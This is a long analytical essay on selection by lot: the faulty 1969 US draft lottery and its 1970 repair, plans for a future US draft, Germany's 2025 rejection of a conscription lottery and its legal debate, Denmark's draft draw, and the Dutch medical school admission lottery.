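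Senator Edward Kennedy, who had proposed a draft lottery in 1967, also wrote to the president of the National Academy of Sciences in December to ask whether the draw had been "a random selection as required by law." The statute itself required selection "in an impartial manner," and Nixon's proclamation ordered officials to carry out the drawing impartially. Neither text defines "impartial." The 1969 draw was impartial if the word means that no official favored anybody, since Pascoe and Fox seem to have been merely careless, but not if it means that every man had the same chance.

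The men born in December got no remedy. Nixon's order fixed each man's number for as long as he remained subject to random selection, and the Selective Service called men in 1970 by the numbers from the faulty draw. A second draw would also have been hard to defend, because it would have taken safe numbers away from men who had already made plans around them, so a lottery's flaws need to be fixed before the results are known.

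### Repairing the draw

Curtis Tarr, the new director of Selective Service, sent one of his officers, Greg Nelson, to ask university statisticians how to run a better lottery. John Tukey of Princeton was the most helpful. He had already assembled a committee of eminent colleagues to answer Kennedy's questions. Tukey drafted testimony for a Senate hearing in March 1970. Johnson and colleagues found the draft among Tukey's papers but no record that he delivered it.

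Tukey's main principle was that "Randomness does not lie in the appearance of a single result." It lies in what we know about the process and how likely each possible outcome was. One toss cannot show whether a coin is fair. To judge the coin, you have to examine it or toss it many times. The government could not hold the draft lottery many times, so it needed a process that people could trust before the drawing.

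On the same evening in 1969, officials also drew the 26 letters of the alphabet to set the order among men who shared a birthday. Starr notes that only three letters from A to M were among the first thirteen. A fair draw would give a split at least as lopsided, in one direction or the other, about once in 60 tries, so the result is unusual but on its own hardly proof that the draw was unfair. December's low numbers were stronger evidence of unfairness because the way the capsules were packed explained them.

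Tukey recommended combining several sources of chance, so that a flaw in one would do less damage. In his example, two people each toss a coin and decide by whether the coins match. Even if one of them cheats with a two-headed penny, the coins match half the time as long as the other coin is fair. If the coins land heads with probabilities p and q, they match with probability ½ + 2(p − ½)(q − ½). Two coins that each land heads 60 percent of the time match 52 percent of the time, so a bias of ten points in each coin shrinks to two. This works only if the tosses are independent.

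Tukey proposed two separate draws for the draft. One would match each date with an arbitrary number from 501 to 866, and the other would match those numbers with places 1 to 366 in the order of call. If 16 June was matched with 864 and 864 with 137, men born on 16 June would be 137th in line. He suggested holding the draws in cities far apart or using a different method for each.

Tukey thought that a published table of random numbers was the best single device, better than coins, dice or cards. A committee could have used one in an office and announced the result. But he recognized that the public might not trust a table, and wrote that "there remains a place for drawings from a bowl." Statisticians had learned that the capsules should be as alike as possible in size, weight and smoothness, and that the container should keep turning.

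In May 1970 Jonathan Still, a graduate student at the University of Chicago, wrote to Selective Service suggesting that officials use a random number table to decide the order in which capsules went into the bowl, and then hold a public drawing as before. A colonel sent back a generic reply. Still's professor forwarded the letter to Tukey, and the agency's final procedure closely resembled Still's idea, though Johnson and colleagues cannot prove that it came from him.

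The National Bureau of Standards gave Tarr's staff 25 random orderings of the dates and 25 of the numbers 1 to 365, each in an envelope. Someone picked one envelope from each set, and staff loaded date capsules into one clear plastic cylinder and number capsules into another in the chosen orders. The staff had tested how long the cylinders had to turn by filling them with equal numbers of black and white capsules and watching the colors mix. They settled on an hour of turning before the draw and several turns between picks. On 1 July 1970 officials paired each date drawn from one cylinder with a number drawn from the other. This way, good mixing in either cylinder is enough to make the pairing random, as with Tukey's coins.

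Starr compared the two halves of the year and found no sign of bias in the 1970 draw. By Tukey's principle, this result proves little by itself, since a bad process can produce an outcome that looks fair. The statistician David Moore said of the procedure, "It's awful, but it's random." The procedure is better evidence than the test because it left few ways for bias to enter.

Before the 1970 draw, a Selective Service spokesman said the agency wanted one that "appears impartial," both to professionals and to the men whose lives were involved. Starr admires the choice of "appears." The word echoes Baker's promise of 1917, but an appearance of fairness had also reassured people for a few weeks in December 1969, when the draw from a glass bowl was televised. Viewers saw the drawing but not the weekend of packing that had spoiled it. In 1970 the public could watch the cylinders, and experts could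 also check the random tables and trial runs.

Starr asks students whether a draw was necessary. Births fall fairly evenly through the year, so officials could have called men in calendar order, starting with 1 January, and birthdays would still have been an arbitrary basis for selection. But birthdays are known in advance, so whoever chose the starting date could have chosen it to protect his own son. Stone thinks a lottery should keep out bad reasons of this kind.

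### A fair draw for an unpopular war

The lottery did not calm opposition to the draft. The Saturday Evening Post cites the peace historian David Cortright, who wrote that Nixon's task force on moving to a volunteer army reported draft resistance growing "at an alarming rate" in 1970. The Post concludes that the lottery increased opposition to the war, but the timing alone is not enough to establish that, because in the spring of 1970 Nixon also sent troops into Cambodia, and National Guardsmen shot and killed four students at Kent State University during the protests that followed.

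Someone who refused to go to Vietnam in 1970 may not have objected to the lottery itself. The people who attacked the 1969 lottery that winter complained that it was not random enough. Kennedy, the statisticians and eventually the White House all accepted an equal chance as the right standard and blamed officials for failing to meet it. But these critics were mostly politicians and academics, and the men who had to serve may have felt differently.

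*Caught in the Draft* (Robert Erikson and Laura Stoker, 2011) gives better evidence of how losing the draw affected those men. It uses interviews with members of the high school class of 1965, conducted before the lottery existed and again afterwards. Men with low draft numbers became more opposed to the war, more liberal and more likely to vote Democratic than men with high numbers. They were also more likely to abandon the party they had identified with as teenagers. Military service did not account for the difference, so the threat of the draft seems to have been enough to cause it. Some of the effect remained when researchers interviewed the men again in the 1990s.

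Because the numbers were assigned at random, Erikson and Stoker can attribute the difference to the numbers themselves. The faulty mixing weakens this inference slightly, because men born late in the year had lower numbers on average, but birth month probably had little influence on a man's politics. A more important limitation is that the survey answers show what men thought of the war and the parties, and a man could consider the draw perfectly fair and still hate the war.

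Even so, the study is awkward for anyone who hopes that a fair procedure will reconcile people to a bad result. Tyler's Chicago findings were more encouraging, but most of the encounters with the police and courts that he studied had much lower stakes than a year in Vietnam. A lottery can address the complaint "Why me and not him?" but does not resolve the objection of a man who asks why anybody should go. Under the old system, he might have directed some of his anger at the local board. After 1969 he could not blame a board member for his place in line, and it would be natural to blame the government that had started the war.

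The lottery also divided young men in one evening into those in danger and those who were fairly safe. Erikson and Stoker's comparison cannot separate how far low numbers pushed men to the left from how far high numbers relaxed them, because either effect would produce the same gap between the two groups.

Nixon had wanted to replace the draft with a volunteer army, and the lottery lasted only until that happened. The legal authority to induct men expired on 30 June 1973 (Congressional Research Service, 2017), and the United States has drafted nobody since.

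### The next draft

Men in the United States between the ages of 18 and 26 still have to register for a possible draft. A man who doesn't register commits a felony, for which a court can send him to prison for as long as five years and fine him as much as $250,000, according to Roll Call's *Automatic draft registration, recruiting tweaks included in NDAA* (2025). In December 2025 Congress passed a law that makes the Selective Service System responsible for registering them from 19 December 2026, using data from other federal agencies.

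Automatic registration is a smaller change than it sounds. ABC News' *What to know about the automatic system to register young men* (2026) reports that 46 states and territories already register men automatically in some form, for example when they get a driver's license, and that building the national system costs about $6 million. The law is unrelated to the American war with Iran, though the war has made any talk of a draft more sensitive.

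It is unclear whether the agency will be ready. Hasbrouck's *Selective Service Withdraws Proposed Rules for 'Automatic' Draft Registration* (2026) reports that the agency sent its proposed rules to the White House in March 2026 and withdrew them on 23 July. Hasbrouck, who went to prison in the 1980s for organizing resistance to registration, thinks the White House feared the rules would hurt it politically. That may be right, but neither the White House nor the agency gave a reason. COMD's *Automatic Registration for a Military Draft?!* (2026), a leaflet from a group that opposes the draft, states that the agency had published no details of the program by 27 November.

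Before registered men could be drafted, Congress and the president would have to restore the power to induct them. The statute would then require selection in an "impartial manner," as it did in 1969. It permits random selection but does not require it. The Selective Service System's commitment to a lottery is in its regulations and plans, which are easier to change than a statute.

Those plans draw heavily on the 1970 repairs to the lottery. The Selective Service System's *Lottery* describes two air-blown machines, one with balls marked with dates and the other with numbered balls. Officials would draw a ball from each and pair them. If 4 August were paired with 32, men born on that day would wait until the agency had called numbers 1 to 31. Observers from public interest groups would watch both the drawing and the loading, which was not shown on camera in 1969. Men turning 20 in the year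 of the draft would go first, then those turning 21, and so on up to 25. This reverses the old rule of taking the oldest first and limits a man's greatest risk to a single year.

A future draft might not choose everyone by lottery. Hasbrouck reports that the agency's war games in January 2026 gave priority to a draft of people with special skills, such as welders, linguists and air traffic controllers, which could take in men and women up to age 45. Such a draft would select people mainly by their trade. A lottery could only choose among people with the same skill, and somebody in the government would have to decide which skills counted.

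Automatic registration also changes what could go wrong with an ordinary draw. *Selective Service System wants to wargame the draft* (Peck, 2026) quotes the agency's admission that it relies on "outdated assumptions" and on old data that do not fully reflect the present population. Under the new law the agency must notify men that it has registered them and explain how to get off the list if they are exempt, but notices sent to old addresses will not reach them.

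The draw needs one fact about each man, his date of birth. Under the regulation reproduced in FindLaw's *Random selection procedures for induction*, the date in the agency's records on the day before the lottery is conclusive. This sensibly stops men from claiming a different birthday after seeing the results. But until now most men have supplied the date themselves, either directly or through a form they filled in. If software copies it from another agency's files and the file is wrong, a man could receive the number for the wrong birthday, even in a perfectly random draw, and have no way to correct it afterwards.

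## Why did Germans reject a draft lottery in 2025?

Germany suspended conscription in 2011. By 2025 its army, the Bundeswehr, had about 184,000 soldiers and wanted roughly 260,000 by 2035, but the governing parties disagreed about how to find them. According to *Germany's military service reform*, an analysis by the Warsaw research institute OSW, Chancellor Friedrich Merz's Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) wanted compulsory service, while the Social Democrats (SPD) wanted to keep relying on volunteers. For a few days in October, a lottery looked like a way to satisfy both sides.

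### From first step to last resort

Defence Minister Boris Pistorius, a Social Democrat, had sent parliament a bill under which doctors would examine whole birth years of young men. On 12 October 2025 the press reported that negotiators from the two parties had agreed on a different plan. *Ergänzendes Rechtsgutachten zum neuen Wehrpflichtgesetz* (Werdermann and Armbrust, 2025), a legal opinion commissioned by Greenpeace, describes it. Every young man would fill in a questionnaire, and a draw would pick some for a medical examination. If too few men volunteered, the army would conscript from those already picked. This would save work for the examiners. A larger share of the men examined would also serve, which was supposed to answer complaints about unfairness.

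Pistorius opposed the deal and kept to his plan to examine whole birth years. Others in his party disliked the lottery too. The agreement collapsed within days, and the bill went to its first reading on 16 October without it.

*Losverfahren und Wehrgerechtigkeit* (2025), by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the German parliament's research service, describes how the lottery then lost its remaining supporters. President Frank-Walter Steinmeier expressed doubts unusually early in the legislative process. The Bundeswehr's most senior officer, Carsten Breuer, came out against a lottery on 3 November. Thomas Röwekamp, the Christian Democrat who chairs the defence committee, had defended it as fair in mid-October but had dropped his support by 4 November. Newspapers wrote of a "lottery army" and a state wheel of fortune, and some mentioned the American draft lotteries for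 the Vietnam War.

The coalition settled on a compromise in mid-November, and the Bundestag passed the law on 5 December. Section 2a, in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Wehrdienstes* (2025), leaves room for a lottery, but only at the end of a long series of steps:

1. Men born in 2008 or later fill in a questionnaire, and from July 2027 they all have to undergo a medical examination. Women can take part if they wish.
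2. If too few people volunteer, or the security situation demands it, the Bundestag can pass a further law that introduces conscription to meet the army's needs.
3. If there are then more suitable men than the army needs, a random procedure may choose among them, provided that officials have exhausted all other measures.
4. Parliament has to legislate on how that procedure would work.

Germany rejected a lottery for deciding whom to examine but kept open a lottery among men whom doctors had already found fit. The law does not define the "other measures", although the Wissenschaftliche Dienste had already raised the question of what they were in the November compromise.

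So far, nobody has had to take part in a draw. Walsroder Zeitung's *Neuer Wehrdienst sorgt für mehr Bundeswehr-Bewerber* (2026) reports that the defence ministry was pleased with the first half-year of the new service, with applications up and 530 recruits firmly scheduled. The first compulsory examinations came early. According to ntv's *Bundeswehr beginnt mit Pflicht-Musterungen* (2026), hundreds of men received summonses in the summer of 2026 and could no longer be excused for lack of interest in serving. On 7 November, Deutschlandfunk's *Pistorius sieht Personalplanung der Bundeswehr auf gutem Weg* (2026) quoted the defence minister as saying that recruitment was above the law's target and conscription was unnecessary for now. But Rudolf Scharping, a former Social Democratic defence minister, expects conscription to return, according to Schwarzwälder Bote's *Scharping rechnet mit Wiedereinführung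 der Wehrpflicht*.

### Two polls, a week apart

The polling firm Forsa asked Germans about conscription just before the deal became public, and about the lottery just after the deal collapsed. On 9 and 10 October, 54 percent of 1,008 respondents wanted conscription back and 41 percent did not, according to Baltic News' *Poll*. On 16 and 17 October, 76 percent of 1,000 respondents thought selecting conscripts by lot was unjust and 21 percent thought it was fair. osna.fm's *Draft Conscription Lottery Sparks Public Outcry* (2025) breaks the results down by party.

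| | For conscription | Call selection by lot unjust | Smallest share that could hold both views |
|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 54% | 76% | 30% |
| CDU/CSU voters | 74% | 65% | 39% |
| SPD voters | 58% | 75% | 33% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. Since 54 percent want conscription and 76 percent think a lottery unjust, at least 30 percent of the public must hold both views, if the two samples represent the same public. That is more than half of those who want conscription. Each poll has a margin of error of about three points, which could lower the share to around half, and the party figures are less precise because they come from smaller groups. Even so, people who would reject any draft cannot account for all of the opposition to the lottery.

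Opponents of conscription probably account for much of the opposition to the lottery. Someone who thinks the state should not force anyone into the army is unlikely to call a method of forcing people fair. Among supporters of the Left party, 80 percent opposed conscription and 78 percent rejected the lottery, according to DW's *Germany news* (2025), which is about what one would expect if most of them rejected the lottery because they opposed conscription. When the law passed in December, thousands of pupils went on strike in more than 90 towns and cities. The placards described in the Rosa-Luxemburg-Stiftung's *Die Wehrpflicht hat noch niemandem geschadet*, a pamphlet against conscription, attack compulsory service itself.

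DW reports that only 37 percent of 18- to 29-year-olds wanted conscription, against 61 percent of people aged 60 or over. Yet 34 percent of men aged 18 to 29, who might have to enter the draw, considered the lottery fair, compared with 21 percent of the public. A sample of 1,000 adults would normally include only about 80 such men, so the true figure could easily be ten points higher or lower. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people dislike a lottery because they fear being drawn.

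The political scientist Hubertus Buchstein offered a different explanation in *Das Los der Soldaten* (Verfassungsblog, 15 October 2025). He argued that resistance came mainly from the political left, which he said is suspicious of chance on principle, and that there are sometimes good grounds for deciding without weighing supposedly relevant reasons. The poll taken over the next two days doesn't support his claim about the left. Voters of the far-right AfD rejected the lottery most often, at 84 percent, compared with 81 percent of Green voters, and nearly two-thirds of conservative voters rejected it.

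The gap between the two polls shows that support for a draft did not necessarily mean support for a draft lottery, but the polls don't show what the people who answered "unjust" would have preferred. Some may have wanted the army to pick the fittest. Others may have objected that doctors would not examine everyone, that women were exempt, or that most men would not have to serve. The answers may also have reflected the particular lottery proposed, which had just embarrassed the government.

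Other surveys suggest that many people wanted everyone to serve in some way. The University of Hamburg's *Study on Compulsory Military Service and Voluntary Alternatives* (2025) asked 2,279 people in July about several models. The most popular, with 42 percent, was a year of service for both men and women, in the army or in social institutions. Just under 30 percent rejected every form of compulsory service. In mid-November, a Forsa poll reported by osna.fm found about three-quarters in favour of six months of compulsory civic service for all citizens. Many respondents are too old to serve and would not bear the burden they support. Still, these results fit the second Forsa poll, because people who think everyone should share a burden have a reason to dislike a procedure that puts all of it on a few.

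### Equal chances or equal burdens

German lawyers argued over the same point. The constitution's provision on military service and its guarantee of equality together imply a principle called *Wehrgerechtigkeit*, or fairness in military service. Conscription is a general duty, so the state must spread it evenly, keep exemptions few and base them on relevant grounds.

The Federal Constitutional Court said in 1978 that when the army needs fewer men than are available, the state does not have to call up everyone born in a given year. It may select by criteria connected with the army's needs, such as an aptitude test or the fitness grade doctors assign, but it must not select arbitrarily. The court added that men's willingness to make a personal sacrifice depends partly on selection not being arbitrary. It offered this claim about perceived legitimacy as common sense, not as an empirical finding.

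Opponents of the lottery take the principle to mean that a difference in treatment needs a reason found in the person concerned. On this view, a man can be excused for a bad back but not for a lucky number. Werdermann and Armbrust describe the lottery as an exemption for everyone who isn't drawn. They think it doesn't matter that all the men had the same chance beforehand, because fairness in military service concerns equality in the burden people end up carrying, and that burden is unequal if one man serves six months and his neighbour none.

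Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Constitutional Court, defended the lottery in an opinion for the Christian Democrats. According to a summary by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste, he argued that calling up entire birth years would overwhelm the Bundeswehr, so the state has to limit the numbers. It has already stretched the exemptions about as far as it can, and stricter fitness standards would put the whole burden on the fittest men. A lottery gives everyone the same chance, and the army's need for a limited number of soldiers is a relevant reason for using one.

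The army's needs explain why only some men serve but not why a particular man does, which weakens this defence. The lawyer Thomas Voland made this point in 2007 with the example of three equally fit conscripts, of whom the army takes only one. He wrote that only chance could explain why it took that man, and so the different treatment would have no justification.

But Voland's example counts against any method of taking one man out of three, not just a lottery. If the three men are equally fit, nothing about them can justify choosing one over the others. An official who picked the second man because he seemed keener would be inventing a reason, which Elster thought lotteries could spare us. Someone who accepts Voland's objection has to call up all three, call up none, or find the other two an equivalent duty elsewhere. A draft that takes only a small part of each birth year cannot meet that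 requirement, with or without a lottery.

Di Fabio's suggestion of holding the draw before the medical examination looks like an attempt to get around this. Courts compare the number of men who serve with the number available, and men who have not been examined do not count as available. Suppose a birth year has 1,000 men, half of them fit, and the army needs 50. If doctors examine everyone, they find 500 fit men, and one in ten of those serves. If a draw first picks 100 men and doctors examine only those, about 50 are fit and nearly all of them serve. The second ratio looks much fairer, but in both cases 50 of the 1,000 men serve. Werdermann and Armbrust are right that this only moves the problem to an earlier stage. The army also loses information it could have used, since nobody learns which of the other 900 men were fit.

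Defenders of the lottery can point to German precedents. A law of 1874 used lots to set the order in which the German Empire called up recruits, and West Germany's conscription law of 1960 did the same for men who had passed their examination. Werdermann and Armbrust reply that the 1960 lottery fixed only the order of call, though they would accept a temporary lottery during the return to a general draft. That distinction matters less than it seems, because the American lotteries also fixed only an order, and the men at the end of it were never called up. An order of call spreads the burden equally only if the army eventually reaches the end of the list.

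### Chance and arbitrariness

Werdermann and Armbrust also call a lottery "objectively arbitrary" because it isn't based on any relevant difference between the men. Their critics think this confuses chance with arbitrariness. In *Was dem Parlament zufällt* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), the legal scholar Fuchs argues that in German constitutional law, a decision is arbitrary when the state follows improper criteria. The German word for arbitrariness, *Willkür*, contains the word for will, and an arbitrary official imposes his own will, for example by sparing his friends' sons. A lottery follows no criteria, and nobody's will influences the result.

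The Wissenschaftliche Dienste accept this and conclude that a lottery does not break the ban on arbitrary treatment, as long as the technical arrangements rule out manipulation. That condition is a little too narrow, because nobody is known to have manipulated the capsules in the 1969 American draft lottery, yet careless mixing still made men born in December more likely to be drafted.

The distinction is sound, and it matches Stone's argument that lotteries keep bad reasons out of decisions, but it doesn't settle the case. Fuchs shows that a drafted man cannot complain that an official picked him for a bad reason, but Werdermann and Armbrust think the state owes him a good one. In Creel and Hellman's terms, a lottery's rule is consistent but gives no good reason for choosing one person over another. Whether that is wrong depends on whether a good reason was available.

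### Handing out benefits and imposing burdens

German authorities already use chance to allocate things such as university places and market pitches, and the electoral law provides for drawing lots if two candidates tie in a constituency. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste think these examples offer only limited support for a draft lottery, because they concern different relations between the citizen and the state.

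- A university place or a market pitch is a benefit that the state hands out. A person who loses the draw goes without something he wanted but keeps the freedoms he had.
- A tied election concerns taking part in politics.
- Conscription is an intrusion by the state into a person's freedom. A man who is unlucky in the draw loses at least six months, along with his plans for them.

Werdermann and Armbrust argue that military service intrudes more deeply than almost any other measure that doesn't respond to a person's own conduct, and that a man can do nothing to influence a draw. They conclude that courts should examine a draft lottery especially strictly, while a lottery for limited benefits may be acceptable. This distinction conflicts with the idea, taken from Elster, that exemption from a burden is another scarce good, so that a draft and an oversubscribed school pose the same problem.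 The arithmetic is the same, but a state has to justify more when it compels people than when it runs out of things to give.

The distinction gives the state a reason to look harder for alternatives to a lottery, but it does not show that the alternatives treat people better. A healthy man did not choose his good health, so selecting him for it also burdens him for something he can't help. Where men can influence the criterion, some will harm themselves to avoid selection, as Elster noted of would-be draft dodgers. A burden may also be easier to divide than a benefit. The state could ask everyone for a shorter service or a civilian one, but it can't usefully split a place at medical school. This seems a better argument for treating the two cases differently, and it again favors asking something of everyone over drafting a few men.

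The same difference between benefits and burdens applies to software that selects people. A program that shortlists job applicants distributes an opportunity, while one that helps a judge decide whom to keep in jail before trial helps take away a person's liberty.

### May a parliament leave the choice to chance?

Another objection concerns the Constitutional Court's rule, in place since the 1970s, that parliament must make all essential decisions itself, above all those that affect fundamental rights. Lawyers call this the *Wesentlichkeitslehre*, the doctrine of essential matters. In 1978, for example, the court ruled that only the legislature could make the basic decision for or against nuclear power, because it affected citizens so deeply. The doctrine's usual purpose is to stop parliament from handing important questions to ministers.

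The government's bill would have allowed the cabinet to bring back conscription by decree, with the Bundestag's consent. Verfassungsblog's *Die Wehrpflicht ist nicht unwesentlich* (2025) objected that this was a matter for the legislature. The law as passed instead requires a new statute to bring back conscription.

Fuchs extends the doctrine from decisions left to ministers to decisions left to chance. On this view, a parliament that sets up a lottery avoids making a substantive decision that it could defend with reasons. It may do that in minor matters, but selecting soldiers is too important. Fuchs can therefore accept that a lottery is not arbitrary and still argue that parliament may not use one to select soldiers. A loose precedent is the Constitutional Court's 1981 ruling that the legislature could not leave scarce broadcasting capacity to chance or to the free play of forces, and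 had to set the conditions for access itself. The same concern applies to a parliament that lets a decision-making model work out the criteria.

The broadcasting case may apply only partly to a draft. The court wanted to protect diversity of opinion on the air, so there were relevant grounds for preferring one applicant to another, and a lottery would have ignored them. There may be no such grounds for choosing among men whom doctors have found equally fit. A parliament also decides a good deal when it sets who is eligible, how many men the army needs and what odds each man has. Fuchs's objection is much stronger against the October plan, which would have drawn lots before anyone knew which men were suitable.

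The Wissenschaftliche Dienste disagree, writing that using the lottery only as a last resort makes no difference under the doctrine of essential matters. They doubt that an ordinary law can turn a general duty into a selective one without amending the constitution, and consider it far from certain that a call-up based on a lottery would survive in court. They also acknowledge that the surplus of men may be so small that the objection becomes much weaker. No ruling settles the matter, and the Constitutional Court never reviewed the lottery of 1960, which predates the doctrine.

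### The Danish draw

Denmark has long chosen conscripts by lot. Young people attend a day of tests, and those found fit draw a number. The armed forces take volunteers first and call up others by number only if places remain. Women used to take part voluntarily, but those who turn 18 after 1 July 2025 have the same obligation as men.

Denmark's order of steps is much closer to the German law's than to the October plan's. Doctors examine people before the draw, so it covers only those who could serve, and including women removes one complaint about unequal burdens. The Danish system still fails Werdermann and Armbrust's test, since some people serve and others don't.

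Denmark has long had a draft lottery, but volunteers have filled nearly all the places in recent years, so for most people a low number has had no consequences. The lottery's survival is therefore weak evidence that Danes would accept it if it regularly conscripted unwilling people, or that Germans would get used to one. Denmark has decided to lengthen service from four months to eleven, which could make volunteers harder to find and lead to more call-ups.

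## When do admission lotteries last, and when are they abolished?

The German lawyers who objected to drafting soldiers by lot were more accepting of lotteries for benefits such as university places, but applicants and their parents have sometimes objected to those too. San Francisco dropped a lottery for its most prestigious public high school after two years. The Netherlands filled its medical schools by lottery for about four decades, abolished the lottery in 2017 and has since partly restored it.

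### The Dutch medical lottery

Until the 1970s, anyone in the Netherlands with the right school subjects could study medicine. As applications and costs grew, the government capped the number of places at the number of doctors it expected to need. Politicians argued for years before they settled on a weighted lottery, according to ten Cate in *Rationales for a Lottery Among the Qualified to Select Medical Trainees*. Accounts of when it began range from 1972 to 1976. Because the lottery replaced open admission, no group lost an advantage it had held under an earlier competitive system.

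An applicant's chance of admission depended on their average grade in the final school exams, which the Dutch mark from one to ten, with six as a pass. *The returns to medical school in a regulated labor market* (Ketel, Leuven and colleagues, 2013) lists the weights for 1988 to 1999. An applicant with a weight of 2 had twice the chance of one with a weight of 1.

| Average grade | Share of applicants | Weight |
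|---|---|---|
| 8.5 or more | 2% | 2.00 |
| 8.0 to 8.5 | 5% | 1.50 |
| 7.5 to 8.0 | 9% | 1.25 |
| 7.0 to 7.5 | 21% | 1.00 |
| 6.5 to 7.0 | 22% | 0.80 |
| Below 6.5 | 30% | 0.67 |
| No Dutch exam grades | 11% | 1.00 |

Losing was expensive. Ketel and colleagues used the draws to estimate that doctors earned at least 20 percent more in every year after graduation than they would have in their next-best occupation, and almost 50 percent more twenty-two years after the lottery. But until 1999 losers could try again as often as they liked. Of those who lost their first draw, 69 percent applied again, and one person applied nine times. About 72 percent of all first-time applicants eventually got in, so for many of them a lost draw meant only a delay.

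### The applicant with a 9.6

In July 1996 Meike Vernooy was 17 and expected to leave school with an average of 9.6. Times Higher Education's *Star student challenges lottery* (1996) reports that Erasmus University in Rotterdam guaranteed her a place whatever the lottery result. She had worked in a research laboratory there in her own time. The education minister, Jo Ritzen, questioned whether the guarantee was legitimate, and the university dropped it when it faced legal action. The computer gave her number 5,175, which left her little chance. Parents of other unlucky applicants formed a group called Lottery Losers. Vernooy went on to lose three draws in a row.

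A case like Vernooy's was almost certain to happen sooner or later. About 6,000 people applied each year for 1,750 places, roughly a hundred of them in the top band. If their grades were typical of the period, an applicant in that band had about a 63 percent chance in each draw and would lose three in a row about one time in twenty. Ritzen (1997), in *Toelating tot opleidingen met een numerus fixus*, told parliament that 72 of the medical applicants for 1995–96 with an average of 8 or more had already lost once, and another 15 had lost twice. Vernooy probably became the famous one because a university had publicly said it wanted her.

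A commission under the psychologist Pieter Drenth proposed giving half the places to the applicants with the highest grades, 40 percent by unweighted lottery and up to 10 percent for work or research experience. Ritzen replied that a lottery might be objective but that few people were emotionally at peace with it. He supported the commission's aim of letting applicants take their *lot* into their own hands, a pun on the Dutch word for both fate and a lottery ticket.

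Ritzen proposed to admit everyone with an average of 8 directly, which he expected to fill about a fifth of the medical places. He feared that reserving half the places would cause a scramble for marks, because the cut-off would then be about 7.3 or 7.4, which many more pupils could hope to reach. The other applicants would still enter a weighted lottery. Ritzen wrote that the lottery had caused no discontent among applicants with lower grades, and the commission thought that no fully qualified applicant should be ruled out from the start. He was wary of selecting on motivation or personality because such judgements are subjective, and the commission had warned that they could favour one social class.

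This compromise follows the philosophers' advice quite closely. People with clearly stronger claims get places directly, as Fumagalli would want, and the lottery decides among people whose claims are harder to tell apart. The compromise did not satisfy parliament for long.

By the time the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, debated the reform in January 1999, the bill also let institutions select some students by their own criteria. Lambrechts, a member of the liberal party D66, cited Vernooy as proof that the system needed more room for motivation and achievement. Wijn, a Christian Democrat, called the bill an artificial and fragile compromise. He pointed out that an institution could reject an applicant as unsuitable and then have to admit her because she won the lottery.

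From 2000 Dutch medical schools could select up to half of their students, and that share kept growing. In 2008 the medical students' platform wanted every faculty to select students but was not yet ready to give up the weighted lottery (Dekker, 2008). The lottery ended under a 2013 law that took effect for students starting in 2017, according to *Decentralised selection*, a page by the federation of Dutch university hospitals (NFU). The idea, according to Cursor's *Lottery system returns to higher education*, was that students should be admitted for their talent and motivation, not by chance.

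Vernooy's bad luck set off the reforms, but it does not explain why they ended in abolition, since applicants with her grades were admitted automatically after 2000. By 2017 the objection had widened from "the best should not lose" to "applicants should control their own fate," which changing the lottery's weights could not resolve. Medical schools had also been running their own selection procedures for years, so abolishing the lottery required little that was new.

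### Were the selected students better?

While selection and the lottery ran side by side, researchers could compare students admitted by each route. *Selection and lottery in medical school admissions* (Wouters, Croiset and colleagues, 2018) reviews the results. Some studies found that selected students got higher grades or dropped out less. Many found no difference, and gaps tended to shrink as students progressed. The one consistent finding was that students with the highest school grades did best in the preclinical and clinical years. The people who were angry about Vernooy therefore had a reasonable objection in her case, but it doesn't apply to the great majority of applicants.

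The results also vary by school. *Selection of medical students*, by Urlings-Strop, Stijnen and colleagues, compared 389 selected students in Rotterdam with 938 who had entered by weighted lottery between 2001 and 2004. The selected students there studied faster and dropped out less, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Selecting Med Students Proves Effective*. Maastricht also found that selected students did better, while Groningen found little difference, according to the magazine's *House of Representatives supports return of lottery system*.

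Some of the advantage may come from the kind of person who signs up for a selection procedure. In one study, applicants who failed selection and then got in by lottery also did better than students who had entered only the lottery. Ten Cate notes that nobody has reported a difference between the groups after graduation.

Wouters and colleagues also cite a calculation that selection raises the success rate from 81.3 to 83.1 percent, or about six more successful students per medical school each year. It assumes that about 80 percent of students would succeed anyway and that schools admit about 60 percent of applicants. The 60 percent looks too high, since the schools now report at least three applications per place. If they admit only a third of applicants and their tests predict success equally well, the gain is roughly three percentage points, or ten or eleven students per school. The gain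 stays small because most people with the required diploma succeed.

### The lottery returns

Selection also caused grievances. More than forty students said they had repeated a school year on purpose to raise their grades. Erasmus Magazine's *Indirect discrimination?* describes expensive courses that prepare applicants for the tests, and cites the sociologist Lianne Mulder's finding that children of doctors get in more easily. According to Times Higher Education's *Netherlands plots cautious return to degree admission lotteries* (2023), the education inspectorate expected in 2017 that selection would change the intake somewhat without harming access. The inspectorate later criticised the procedures for creating unequal opportunities.

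Erasmus Magazine also describes a pupil it calls Lisa, who had high grades but scored unexpectedly low on a medical school's personality test. She asked to see her results, and the school refused. "You wonder what is wrong with you," she said. A year later a medical school admitted her. Wouters and colleagues expect rejection by lottery to damage an applicant's self-esteem less than rejection by selection, but note that hardly anyone has studied this. Ten Cate, who favors lotteries among the qualified, acknowledges that applicants generally prefer selection and find it hard to accept a rejection they could not influence.

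In 2020 the Dutch parliament voted to let programmes use lotteries again, and the law took effect in 2023. The government cited the lack of diversity among admitted students. Dutch opinion remains divided. In a 2024 consensus study, *Investigating the support for equitable admissions policies in health professions education*, ten stakeholders preferred a lottery, ten preferred selection and none wanted a mixture.

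Groningen was the first medical school to return to a lottery, in 2025. Its brochure for applicants, *Geneeskunde 2025-2026*, announced that an unweighted lottery would decide all 410 places. The university's rules no longer allow a weighted lottery like the old national one. Its *UG framework for admission to fixed quota degree programmes* (2023) permits only selection, an unweighted lottery or a combination of these, partly to minimise inequality of opportunity. Marieke Schuurmans, the vice dean for education, told Erasmus Magazine that the change met little or no resistance, although someone occasionally asked whether Groningen would now get the dummies. She would have preferred to reserve places for applicants from the region, who are more likely to stay and work there.

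By mid-2026 the University of Amsterdam and Radboud University in Nijmegen had also switched entirely to an unweighted lottery. Utrecht filled 238 of its 297 places that way, and the other four schools still selected their students. The shortage continues. Nieuws.nl's *Meer geneeskundestudenten vanaf 2027, maar minder dan advies* (2026) reports that places will rise only from 2,984 to 3,050 in 2027, although the government's advisers recommended 3,330.

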